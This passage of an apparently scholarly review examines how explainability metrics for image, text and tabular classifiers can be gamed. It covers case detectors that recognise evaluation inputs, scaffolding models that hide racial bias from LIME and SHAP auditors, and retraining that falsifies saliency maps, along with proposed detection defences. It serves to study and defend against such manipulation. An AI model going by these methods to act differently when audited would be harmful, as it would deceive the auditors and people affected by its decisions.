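Most SHAPE maps consist of blotches scattered over the image, often away from the object. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the maps fool the metrics and that evaluation should match human opinion. But they judged the maps themselves, without a user study, and a map that people cannot read may still be faithful. SHAPE computes every score from the model's outputs, and the network may really depend on scattered regions. The result shows a gap between a map's score and its usefulness to a person more clearly than it shows that the score is false. To show that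 the score is false, they would need a map that they knew to be wrong about the model.

SHAPE is also closer to RISE than it looks. Suppose the model is f = 3a + b with a = 1 and b = 5, hidden features become zero, and each feature has a 50% chance of staying visible. The four possible masks give outputs of 8, 3, 5 and 0. The average output with a visible is 5.5, and with b visible it is 6.5, so these are the RISE scores. The average fall with a hidden is also 5.5, and with b hidden it is 6.5. In general, if each pixel has a probability p of staying visible, then over all possible masks

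SHAPE(λ) = a constant + p / (1 − p) × RISE(λ).

With the same masking rule and enough masks, the two methods therefore rank the pixels in the same order and get the same insertion and deletion scores. (This assumes SHAPE uses the signed difference. The paper's notation could also mean the absolute difference, but the two are equal whenever masking lowers the class probability.) The differences in the table must then come mostly from different mask settings or sampling error.

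Sampling error might also explain the blotches. By chance, some pixels stay visible in more of the 6,000 masks than others, and the formula gives these pixels lower scores. For a confident prediction, this shifts a score by about 0.004. With p = 0.1, SHAPE shrinks differences between RISE scores by a factor of nine, so a difference of 0.02 becomes about 0.002, which is smaller than the sampling error.

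But a map that was mostly noise should not score higher than Grad-CAM on a sound test. Chowdhury and colleagues could have scored random blotches of a similar size as a control. If the blotches had also scored well, the case against the metrics would have been much stronger.

### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

SHAPE does not optimise the scores directly, but doing so is easy, especially for text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, treat an explanation as a set of selected words. They try many sets on the model and keep the one with the best score.

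They used comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two of the criteria that Shanklin and colleagues showed can disagree. For a text x, an explanation e and a model that gives its predicted class a confidence of f, these are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(e alone) − f(x).

High values are good for both. (Shanklin and colleagues, like Hase and colleagues, define sufficiency with the opposite sign, so that low values are good.)

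Even random search scored well on sufficiency, which measures how much a model's confidence changes when it sees only the words an explanation selects. Hase and colleagues drew random sets of words and kept the highest-scoring set, with a budget of about 1,000 model runs per explanation. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only the words that LIME selected lowered a BERT model's confidence by 20.0 percentage points on average. Keeping only the words found by random search raised it by 1.5 points. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

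The paper's own method, Parallel Local Search, starts from ten random sets and improves each through small changes. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, it scored 72.8 points for comprehensiveness, compared with 55.8 for random search and 52.0 for LIME.

Hase and colleagues recommend this search as an explanation method, provided the model has been specially trained on shortened texts. If comprehensiveness is exactly what a user wants to know, the explanation that maximises it is the right one. But as with the tuned explanations in *EVO-LRP*, the score is not independent evidence of faithfulness, because it was used to choose the explanation.

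### A model that recognises the test

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised the same two scores by changing the model instead. Their method works because a text with missing words looks different from an ordinary one.

For example, a model might rate the review "I like this movie. The acting is great" positive with a confidence of 0.7, and an explanation might select the words "like acting is great". If the model's confidence is 0.8 on these words alone and 0.4 on the remaining "I this movie. The", sufficiency is 0.1 and comprehensiveness is 0.3.

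Hsia and colleagues add a second model, the case detector, which classifies each incoming text before the original model responds. With two classes there are five cases: a full review, an explanation for either class, or the remainder of a review after removal of an explanation for either class. The combined system then responds as follows:

- For a full review, it returns the original model's output.
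- For an explanation alone, it sets the confidence in the matching class to 1.
- For a remainder, it sets that confidence to 0.

Sufficiency rises to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and comprehensiveness to 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. These are the highest possible values for a model with a confidence of 0.7. The two scores add up to the confidence on the explanation minus the confidence on the remainder, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

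They tested this on five datasets from the ERASER benchmark: Movies (film reviews), BoolQ, MultiRC (reading comprehension), FEVER (fact-checking) and Evidence Inference (reports of clinical trials). Both the original models and the case detectors were versions of BERT, and each explanation consisted of the top-scoring 10% of the text. Here are some of the results:

| Dataset | Explanation | Comprehensiveness before | After | Sufficiency before | After |
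|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Movies | LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ | Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| MultiRC | Random words | 0.10 | 0.75 | −0.39 | −0.29 |

Sufficiency hardly changed on Movies because the original model's confidence on the explanations alone already averaged 85.8%, which left little room for a gain. The detector classified 99% of ordinary inputs as full texts, so the predictions on them stayed nearly the same. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, did not change on three datasets and fell by at most 1.5 points on the other two.

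Randomly chosen words also scored well after the change. On MultiRC, their two scores added up to 0.47, while no real explanation method exceeded 0.11 without the change.

The published tables contain apparent copying errors. The scores for random words are identical on Movies and BoolQ, and two sets of FEVER scores match those for Evidence Inference. A chart for Movies also shows confidence after the change of 100% for explanations and 1.6% for remainders, so the scores should add up to about 0.98, but the reported scores add up to 0.78. The chart may leave out texts that the detector misclassified. These problems don't affect the basic result, because comprehensiveness also rose by 0.40 to 0.65 on MultiRC, where the scores show no such duplication.

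Hsia and colleagues' claim that the explanations stay the same may not hold for LIME. Attention weights come from one run on the full text, so they should not change. But LIME deletes random words and records the model's response, so the combined system would also receive texts with words missing. If the detector mistook some of these for explanations or remainders, LIME's output would change. The claim clearly holds if the explanation comes from the original model and only the scores come from the combined system.

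The scores are accurate in a narrow sense, since removing the selected words reduces this system's confidence to zero. But the system behaves this way only on texts that no user would submit, so the scores are little help in understanding the predictions that users see. Models that hide bias from LIME and SHAP rely on the same difference between ordinary and altered inputs.

### Explanations that encode the answer

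Some systems choose an explanation first and then predict from it. A selector network picks a few features, and a predictor network sees only these. If the predictor is accurate, the selected features seem to be the important ones.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that when the two networks learn together, the selector can predict the class itself and encode it in its choice of features. For example, it might select the top-left pixel for every 0 and the pixel beside it for every 1, and the predictor would only have to learn this code. They prove that one selected feature is enough to encode the class whenever there are at least as many features as classes and the input fully determines the class. When they limited a method called L2X to one pixel per MNIST digit, its predictor was 96.0% accurate.

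The selector can also leave out a feature that it uses. Suppose a blood test determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's risk of death. The selector can read the blood test, then show the predictor only the scan. The predictor can infer the test result from that choice, so the selector doesn't need to include the blood test in the explanation. On synthetic data with one such feature, L2X and a similar method, INVASE, selected that feature for between 24% and 62% of inputs.

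To detect these problems, Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, which trains a separate network on inputs with a random half of the features hidden, then measures how well that network predicts the label from the explanation alone. Because the network isn't trained with the selector, it can't learn the code. Its accuracy was 11.4% on the one-pixel explanations from L2X, close to guessing. It was 50.3% for INVASE and 86.7% for REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues also designed.

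REAL-X trains its own predictor in the same way as EVAL-X, so the test probably favoured it. In a separate comparison, two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the selected parts of 50 chest X-rays were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the others' ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. This is some independent evidence that its explanations are useful to radiologists, though not that they are faithful.

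Hsia and colleagues found two ways to keep EVAL-X from detecting encoded explanations, and tested both on the Movies dataset. They counted an explanation as detected if accuracy under EVAL-X was more than ten percentage points below the ordinary accuracy of 92.5%.

The simpler attack takes the model's predicted label and selects the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data, measured by each word's frequency under that label divided by its frequency under the other. It uses nothing from the model except the prediction. Explanations of five words or fewer failed, but accuracy under EVAL-X was 83.7% with 10 words, just above the cutoff, and 92.4% with 100.

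The other attack uses the evaluator itself. An attacker with access to the EVAL-X network needs only one word that makes the network output the desired label on its own. Without access, an attacker can train similar networks and choose words by majority vote. When Hsia and colleagues did this with four networks, explanations of one word passed, those of 10 words failed, and those of 50 passed with 83.0%.

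It is debatable whether the simpler attack encodes the label. If it selects "superb" in a positive review, that word is genuine evidence that the review is positive, so it deserves a high EVAL-X score. But the score doesn't show that the model used the word, because EVAL-X tests whether an explanation supports the label. Someone can find words that support a label without knowing anything about how the model reached it.

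### Why unfamiliar inputs distort the scores

Most of these results depend on out-of-distribution inputs. SHAPE uses images that are 90% black, and the case detector works because shortened texts differ from ordinary ones. Even EVAL-X, which trains on incomplete inputs, can receive unfamiliar ones. If training hides each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image with a probability of one half, almost every training image shows between 350 and 430 pixels, and practically none shows just one. The same problem may explain why a single well-chosen word can control EVAL-X's output.

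Hase and colleagues object to such inputs because the model never learned how to respond to them, so its response depends partly on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights. For a single trained model, they reject the common argument that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. If the evaluator replaces some words and the output changes, the replacement caused the change.

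Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the evaluator removes a word by replacing it with a placeholder that never appeared in training. If the model's confidence in the positive label is 0.95 for "superb" and happens to be 0.10 for the placeholder, comprehensiveness is 0.85. If another training run gives 0.90 for the placeholder, comprehensiveness is 0.05, even though both models learned the same thing about "superb".

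How the evaluator removes words also matters. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from film reviews by several methods and measured BERT's accuracy. Accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower when they replaced the words' internal representations with zeros than when they used BERT's standard placeholder for hidden words.

Ordinary models can get very different scores for this reason, even when no one is trying to manipulate the scores. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, compared BERT with RoBERTa, a model of the same basic design with improved training. They used Integrated Gradients to rank the words in each text by importance, then replaced them with a placeholder, most important first, until the predicted class changed. Their fidelity score was 100% minus the average share of the text replaced, counting the share as 100% if the class never changed.

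These results are for Wikipedia comments that the models had to classify as toxic or not. The last row follows from the two above it.

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Fidelity | 30.4% | 11.8% |
| Comments whose predicted class never changed | 9% | 86% |
| Average share replaced when the class did change | 67% | 16% |

The models are about equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice as high. It is hard to conclude from this that BERT's explanations are better. About 91% of the comments in the dataset are not toxic, and removing words from a polite comment should not make it toxic. BERT's predicted class nearly always changed, so it must have labelled many mostly blank comments as toxic. RoBERTa usually kept its original prediction, which seems more sensible but lowers its fidelity score.

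An evaluator could also reverse the result by excluding comments whose class never changed. RoBERTa's fidelity would then be about 84% and BERT's about 33%. The exclusion would be easy to justify, since the test never reached its end point for those comments.

Crothers and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of texts before and after masking. In film reviews averaging about 12 words or word pieces, replacing two moved the representations far from those of normal reviews. They conclude that these scores can help compare explanations of one model, but not the interpretability of different models. Hsia and colleagues' work suggests that even a single model's scores need careful interpretation if its owner had a reason to raise them.

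### What retraining costs and leaves open

One remedy is to train a new network on each set of altered images, as ROAR does, so that the altered inputs are familiar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced ROAR, repeats the training five times for each method and each amount of removal. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tests eight methods at five levels with three repeats. Because this requires training 120 networks, it reports results only for the small images of CIFAR-10. An evaluator can save computation by using fewer methods, fewer repeats or an easier dataset, but each of these could change the ranking.

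*GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR's score describes a series of new networks, so it measures whether an explanation found useful features in the dataset more than whether the explanation describes the original model. If two features carry the same information and the original model uses only one, a faithful explanation selects that one. The new network can use the other, so accuracy doesn't fall and the explanation gets a bad score. And if the choice of removed regions encodes the label, as in L2X, the new network can learn to predict the label from that choice.

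*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* gives a simple example in which an uninformative explanation scores better than a faithful one. An input consists of two coin flips, and the correct label is the result of the first. The model uses the first coin for a random half of its predictions and the second for the rest, and a faithful explanation selects the coin that it used. After the evaluator sets the selected coin to zero, a new network trained on the modified inputs can still reach 75% accuracy, because the first coin remains in half of them. If the explanation always selects the first coin, the new network can only guess, with 50% accuracy. Lower accuracy is better in ROAR, so the constant explanation gets the better score even though it contains no information about the model.

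The shape of the removed region also matters. The same paper reports an experiment that removed half of each bird photograph at random, without using the model. The retrained network's accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Smoothing an attribution map makes the removed pixels clump together, and it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect for its own method, which caught up with the two best methods after smoothing.

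Hase and colleagues propose a remedy for text that needs less computation, called Counterfactual Training. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. They train the model being explained on these copies, so the evaluator does not need a new network for each explanation method. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points on average. Accuracy on shortened texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the method of removing words then made almost no difference.

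The explanation scores got much worse in many cases. On BoolQ, the best comprehensiveness random search reached fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. On SNLI, keeping only the best words the search found had previously raised the model's confidence by 1.5 points, but now lowered it by 15.4. Hase and colleagues think part of the original scores came from unfamiliar inputs, which more easily push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. However, part of the fall in comprehensiveness may reflect a real change in the model, since training on incomplete texts teaches it not to rely on any particular word.

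Counterfactual Training is also of limited use to someone auditing a model already in service, because the retrained version may rely on different words and its explanations need not apply to the original. For a new model, the loss of accuracy seems small enough to accept. But the method cannot guarantee that chance factors in training no longer affect the scores, and it does not protect against a dishonest owner, who could train the model as recommended and then add a case detector.

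## Altered inputs and models that mislead explanations, and what the metrics register

A case detector raises a model's faithfulness scores by changing how the model responds to incomplete texts. Other attacks target the explanation, to mislead the person who receives it. Some robustness, randomisation and faithfulness metrics would reveal such attacks by giving a bad score, but several attacks should leave the scores unchanged or even improve them. Tests of these attacks mostly compared explanations before and after, without computing the metrics, so most claims here about scores are inferences from the formulas.

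### Changing an image but not its prediction

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the explanation of one image look like the explanation of another. Their attack searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖φ(x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

Here x is the original image, φ is the explanation, t is the map the attacker wants, and f is the network's output for all the classes. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, the second keeps the output nearly constant, and γ sets the balance between them. The formula doesn't limit the change to the image, but the changes the search found were hardly visible.

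The search follows the slope of this formula, which depends on how the explanation changes with the image. For a gradient explanation of a ReLU network, that rate of change is zero almost everywhere because the network is piecewise linear. The researchers therefore replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search and tested the finished image on the original network.

They attacked six explanation methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP, on a VGG-16 network, using 100 images for each. After a few thousand steps per image, the maps closely resembled their targets. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks.

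A tiny change to a model's inputs can swap the importance of two features without changing the output. For example, let f be the larger of 3a + b and a + 3b. At a = 1.01 and b = 0.99, the output is 4.02 and the slope scores are (3, 1). At a = 0.99 and b = 1.01, the output is still 4.02, but the slope scores are (1, 3).

A deletion test would not reveal the swap, because both sets of scores are correct. Setting the higher-scoring feature to zero lowers the output to 2.97 in both cases, while setting the other feature to zero would leave 3.03. An arbitrary target explanation is probably easier to detect. If a photo of a dog has the explanation of a cat photo, many of the high scores lie on pixels that are unlikely to matter much to the network's output. Removing those pixels should lower the output slowly, which gives a bad faithfulness score.

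The manipulated explanation would probably score well on the randomisation test. The attacker fitted the altered image to the trained weights, so the target map should disappear when random weights replace them.

### Searching for the worst case

If the altered image lies within the radius set for Max-Sensitivity, the true value is at least the distance between the original map and the manipulated one. Randomly perturbed copies of the original image are unlikely to produce a change nearly that large, because the attacker takes thousands of steps in chosen directions. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a random change typically has only about 0.3% of its length in any one direction.

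Measuring Avg-Sensitivity around the altered image is more promising. Dombrowski and colleagues found that averaging the explanations of noisy copies of that image, as SmoothGrad does, restores the original map. The manipulated map's average distance from the noisy copies' maps is at least its distance from their average, so Avg-Sensitivity should be high, given enough noise. But it may not stand out, because gradient maps of ordinary images can also change a lot under noise.

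Dombrowski and colleagues also derived a limit on how far such an attack can move a normalised gradient explanation in a softplus network:

change in the explanation ≤ β × C × distance along the surface of equal output

C depends on the network's weights, and β sets how sharply each softplus bends. A large β makes the softplus close to a ReLU, so the limit is loose. The distance on a curved surface can also be long even when the two images are nearly identical.

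They propose computing explanations with a small β, around one, without changing the model's predictions. In the small model above, β = 1 turns the slope scores into (2.02, 1.98) and (1.98, 2.02), so the swap has almost no effect. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly, but it proved considerably harder to manipulate. In this case, the better robustness score from smoothing would reflect some real protection, although the smoothed scores are no longer the exact slopes.

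### Whether faithful methods resist

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, found that explanation methods that follow the model more closely were harder to manipulate. Manipulating them required larger changes to the input, but people still could not see those changes.

They did not measure faithfulness by removing features, because removing random features can lower a model's score more than removing those an explanation ranks highest. In one example, with a model that detects security flaws in code, removing the 20% of words that the gradient scored highest lowered the model's score by 72.33%. Using Integrated Gradients to choose the words lowered it by 72.39%, and removing words at random lowered it by 88.13%.

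One of their alternatives starts by training a backdoor into a model, so that a small trigger pattern in the input produces a label the attacker chose. The evaluator saves several versions of the model during training and records two values for each: the probability of the chosen label, and the share of the trigger that falls within the explanation's top 10% of features. A faithful explanation should cover more of the trigger as the model comes to rely on it. In an example with a ResNet18, the correlation between the two values across versions was 0.979 for the gradient and 0.607 for LIME.

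A high correlation does not guarantee good coverage. If the covered share rises from 1% to 2% exactly in step with the probability, the correlation is 1, but the explanation still misses at least 98% of the trigger. In this comparison, "more faithful" means only that coverage follows changes in the probability more closely.

As in the tabular benchmark of Pereira and colleagues, stability did not guarantee faithfulness. LIME and Anchor (which explains predictions with rules and has a formal guarantee of stability) were both stable on CIFAR-10 but had relatively low faithfulness.

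### Retraining a model to change its explanations

An attack on an image works on that image only. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed the model instead, which altered its explanations of images that the attacker had never seen. They continued training a finished network to minimise

classification error + λ × explanation penalty

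The penalty depends on what the attacker wants, and λ sets its weight. In location fooling, the penalty is the squared difference between the explanation and a fixed picture, such as a bright frame around the edge of the image. In top-k fooling, it is the total score of the pixels that the original explanation ranked highest, so training pushes those scores towards zero.

The table shows how often this worked on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The researchers set the thresholds for success themselves and computed LRP at a late layer of the network.

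| Attack and explanation method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Location, LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Top-k, Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Top-k, LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |

Heo and colleagues also tried to swap the explanations for two classes in images that contained both an elephant and a fire engine. The swap succeeded for about 95% of 200 images on VGG19 with LRP, but almost always failed on DenseNet121. Across all 24 retrained models, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points (1.6 on average), a drop that an auditor without the original model would have no reason to notice.

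Retraining can change a model's explanations without changing its predictions on real data, because real data cover only a small part of all possible inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem that fixing a function's values on the data still leaves its slopes free in directions that lead away from the data. Suppose a and b are always equal in real records. The models 3a + b and 4b then make identical predictions on those records, but their slope scores for a and b are (3, 1) and (0, 4). If a is a sensitive feature, an owner can hide its importance without changing any decisions.

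#### What each metric would report

Heo and colleagues computed a faithfulness metric, the area over the perturbation curve, for a DenseNet121 network after top-k fooling of Grad-CAM. The metric scores a deletion test, and higher values are better. The original maps scored almost the same on the original and retrained models, which suggests that both models relied on similar regions. The new maps scored worse than a random order on both models, so the metric detected the attack.

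The researchers had the original maps for comparison, but an auditor usually would not. The auditor would see only that the explanation scored worse than a random order, and the code example from He and colleagues shows that this can also happen to an explanation nobody has tampered with. An owner could make detection even harder by adding a case detector that responds to incomplete images with whatever outputs make the false map score well.

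Robustness metrics would probably reward location fooling, because a map that always highlights the frame is almost a constant explanation.

Passing the randomisation test does not protect an explanation method from manipulation either. Grad-CAM passed the test in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, but Heo and colleagues fooled it more easily than LRP on most networks. To pass, a method must produce explanations that depend on the model's weights, and this dependence also lets the model's owner change the explanations by retraining. Retraining cannot change the output of an edge detector, which fails the test because it does not use the weights.

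A localisation metric would give a bad score to a map that highlights the frame, but also to a correct explanation of a model that uses the background.

Adding small random changes to the weights did not help to detect or undo the manipulation. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Producing a convincing false SmoothGrad map on VGG19 lowered top-5 accuracy by about ten percentage points, which an owner would find difficult to hide. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

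### A model that hides its bias from LIME and SHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP suit an auditor who cannot look inside a model. To explain one decision, both send the model many artificial variations of the record. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that treats these variations differently from real records:

- If the record looks real, use the biased model.
- Otherwise, use a harmless model.

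To tell real records from artificial ones, the attacker creates artificial records the way the explanation method does and trains a classifier on a mixture of both. For LIME, the researchers added random noise to every feature. For KernelSHAP, they replaced randomly chosen features with typical values from the data.

The experiments used data on criminal defendants (COMPAS), crime in US communities, and German credit applicants. The biased model based its decisions only on race in the first two datasets and only on gender in the third. The harmless model used an irrelevant feature. This table shows how often that feature replaced race or gender at the top of the explanation, and how often the combined model made the same decision as the biased one on real records.

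| Dataset | LIME fooled | Same decisions | KernelSHAP fooled | Same decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The attack on LIME was nearly perfect. In one COMPAS case, the score for race changed from −0.42 to 0. In the attack on KernelSHAP, the combined model no longer discriminated in 9% to 25% of the cases where its owner wanted it to. Race also remained the top-ranked feature more often when the harmless model used two irrelevant features instead of one, and the attack then succeeded in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases.

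The attack worked equally well when LIME used a much narrower or wider neighbourhood, or a different measure of distance. But a model built to fool LIME did not fool KernelSHAP, so an auditor who uses both has a better chance of catching an owner who prepared for only one.

The false explanation could score well on a faithfulness metric. Suppose the biased model approves an applicant if r = 1, the harmless model approves if u = 1, and this applicant has both. An evaluator removes features by setting them to zero, and the detector classifies the altered records as artificial, so the harmless model handles them. Removing u changes the decision because the harmless model then rejects the applicant, but it still approves when r is removed. The explanation that names u therefore gets a perfect score, and the true explanation, which names r, gets the worst one.

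This depends on the detector. If changing r alone gives a record that looks real, the biased model makes the prediction and the discrimination shows. Slack and colleagues found that the attack on LIME worked well once the detector's F1 score was above about 0.8. The attack on KernelSHAP began to work at about 0.45, but hid race completely only with a very accurate detector.

Robustness scores would probably also be good, because the harmless model answers the queries around every noisy copy and the explanation stays much the same each time. An auditor who can only submit records could not run the MPRT.

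### Detecting the hidden switch

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for artificial records whose labels do not fit with those of nearby real records. The auditor first collects real records and asks the model to label them. For each further record, the auditor finds its 15 nearest neighbours among these and calculates

score = d(other label) / (d(other label) + d(same label))

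where d is the distance to the farthest of the neighbours with that label. If the farthest neighbour with the same label is at a distance of 1 and the farthest with the other label is at 3, the score is 0.75. Reversing the distances gives 0.25, which is more suspicious. The final measure is roughly the average score of the real records minus the average score of the artificial ones, and a high value suggests an attack.

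| Dataset | LIME, honest model | LIME, attack | KernelSHAP, honest model | KernelSHAP, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

With KernelSHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 caught every attack without a false alarm, but with LIME, only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 did. The honest COMPAS model scored 0.11 with LIME and the dishonest Communities and Crime model scored 0.12, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 over ten runs, so another run could reverse their order.

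Carmichael and Scheirer also derived the working thresholds from the same experiments they report. On COMPAS alone, the gap for LIME is wide, and a separate threshold for each dataset would be safer. But setting one requires an unmanipulated model for comparison, which an auditor does not have.

A second procedure tries to repair the explanation by discarding artificial records with suspicious scores and drawing new ones until the explanation method has enough. This usually brought the sensitive feature back to the top of the ranking, but in one Communities and Crime test with LIME, race rose only to second place.

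Both the queries and the real records used for comparison may be expensive or hard to get. The results became steady only with more than 1,000 artificial records, and a burst of queries could warn the owner that an audit is under way. The researchers did not test occasional use of the attack, which they expect to be harder to detect. *SHLIME* (2025), which proposes a defence, reproduces the original COMPAS results as its reference.

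### Recent tests on security data

In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) tried six published attacks on models that detect phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent online shops. Four of the attacks are meant to hide a chosen feature's importance, and the other two alter a single input.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding (Slack and colleagues' attack) | The response to artificial records | Hid the feature in every case |
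| Output shuffling | The order of the model's scores | One of three variants hid the feature in the phishing example |
| Makrut | The model's weights | The feature's LIME score fell from 0.35 to 0.14 on intrusion data |
| Biased sampling | The records SHAP uses to fill in missing features | The feature's importance changed sign on intrusion data |
| Data poisoning | One input | Rank correlation of 0.92 to 1 with the original explanation |
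| Black box | One input | Succeeded for 8% of shop records and none elsewhere |

Mia and Pritom call the first four highly effective, but the results in their examples are mixed. Makrut moved the feature only from first place to third, and the model's F1 score fell from 82.1 to 76.9. Mia and Pritom describe the effect of biased sampling as a 200% reduction. Taken literally, this means the score changed sign but kept its size, so a ranking by absolute values would still show the feature as important.

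Biased sampling changes neither the model nor the input, so it is hard to detect with a faithfulness metric. If the evaluator also takes replacement values from the manipulated records, the test uses the attacker's baseline and may favour the manipulated explanation.

The input attacks failed on these datasets but succeeded on images. An image has thousands of pixels that an attacker can change slightly, while these datasets had between 3 and 28 usable numerical features. Some altered values were also impossible, such as a web address length that was not a whole number. The comparison is not conclusive, because Mia and Pritom had to write their own version of the black-box attack and ran some of the other searches for only 20 steps. The original study of the black-box attack reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on malware.

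### Choosing among explanations that disagree

A provider may not need to alter anything. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe three ways for a company to pick the explanation that suits it:

- Switch to another explanation method, if the first reveals something unwelcome.
- Keep the method but change its parameters or the software that implements it.
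- Run a method that uses random samples again until it gives a convenient answer, or choose from the several answers that some methods return.

Their main example is the counterfactual explanation, which names changes to a record that would have reversed the decision. They applied ten algorithms to one rejected applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed all 14 features, including sex, and a third found no counterfactual. A bank that favours one demographic group could tell a rejected applicant that twice the income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that belonging to another group would also have secured it. Some algorithms let the provider specify which features may appear in the explanation.

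Rerunning an explanation method can be a very effective way to keep a sensitive feature from ranking first. If the feature comes first in 80% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten runs puts another feature first is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A robustness metric would reveal the variation if the evaluator ran the method, but not if the provider supplied one finished explanation.

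A faithfulness metric may not help either, because the explanations that mainly concern Goethals and colleagues are technically correct. The slope and contribution scores of f = 3a + b are both correct, and a provider can send whichever ranks the sensitive feature lower. It might do so, for example, to avoid liability, promote its beliefs or increase profit. A lender might prefer to recommend changes that involve buying another of its products.

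The evidence for all these attacks comes from laboratory experiments and hypothetical scenarios, not documented misuse. Slack and colleagues used real defendants' records, but they built the racist classifier themselves. These experiments don't show how often companies mislead people in this way, and cases would be hard to find because a customer who receives one explanation cannot see the ones the provider rejected.

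## Ways to make manipulation harder and easier to detect

An evaluator who picks one of 18 settings has the same advantage over readers that a company has over its customers when it picks among several explanations. Researchers have proposed ways to reduce this advantage, such as reporting results for every setting, comparing scores with a baseline, testing the metric before using it, or letting someone else choose the setting. Each makes some kinds of manipulation harder but leaves others possible.

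### Ranking methods under every setting

Wickstrøm and colleagues proposed a defence against their own attack, called mean resilience rank. The evaluator scores every explanation method under every setting in the feasible set, the list of settings that reviewers would accept. Under each setting, the method with the lowest score gets rank 0, the next gets 1, and so on up to M − 1, where M is the number of methods. The ranks are then combined as follows:

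mean resilience rank = (1 / number of settings) × Σ (rank under each setting / M)

A low deletion area is good, so a low mean rank is good too. These are the results for the three methods and four datasets used in the attack, with the standard deviation after the overall figure:

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.14 |
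| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |
| Saliency | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 ± 0.30 |

LRP leads KernelSHAP by 0.02 overall, which is only 0.06 of a place per setting. With spreads this large, the two are practically level.

The paper describes 0 as the best value and 1 as the worst, but with three methods the highest possible value is 2/3, or 0.67. A method ranked at random each time would average 0.33. Saliency's 0.41 is therefore worse than average, although it would look better than average on a scale from 0 to 1.

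The table also seems to contain a misprint. Under any setting, the three methods' values are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so every column should add up to 1, but the PneumoniaMNIST column adds up to 0.91. LRP is the only method whose overall figure does not match its average across the four datasets, so its 0.21 in that column should probably be about 0.30. LRP would still lead on that dataset, but by 0.03 instead of 0.12.

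LRP's ranks on FashionMNIST are also inconsistent, in a way that is harder to explain. Their standard deviation is 0.00, which suggests that LRP came second under every setting, but in the tables for the attack it came last under at least two settings from the same list. Anyone relying on the ranks should check them against the released code first.

If the calculation is right, the procedure stops an author from reporting only the setting that suits the preferred method. However, it requires more computation. For a 28 × 28 image, each explanation takes 28 runs of the model at the starting setting and 588 across all 18 settings. Because the procedure uses ranks, it also counts a narrow lead as much as a large one.

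An author can still influence the result by choosing the competitors. Suppose an evaluator compares methods A and B under three settings, then adds C and D:

| Setting | Two methods, best first | Four methods, best first |
|---|---|---|
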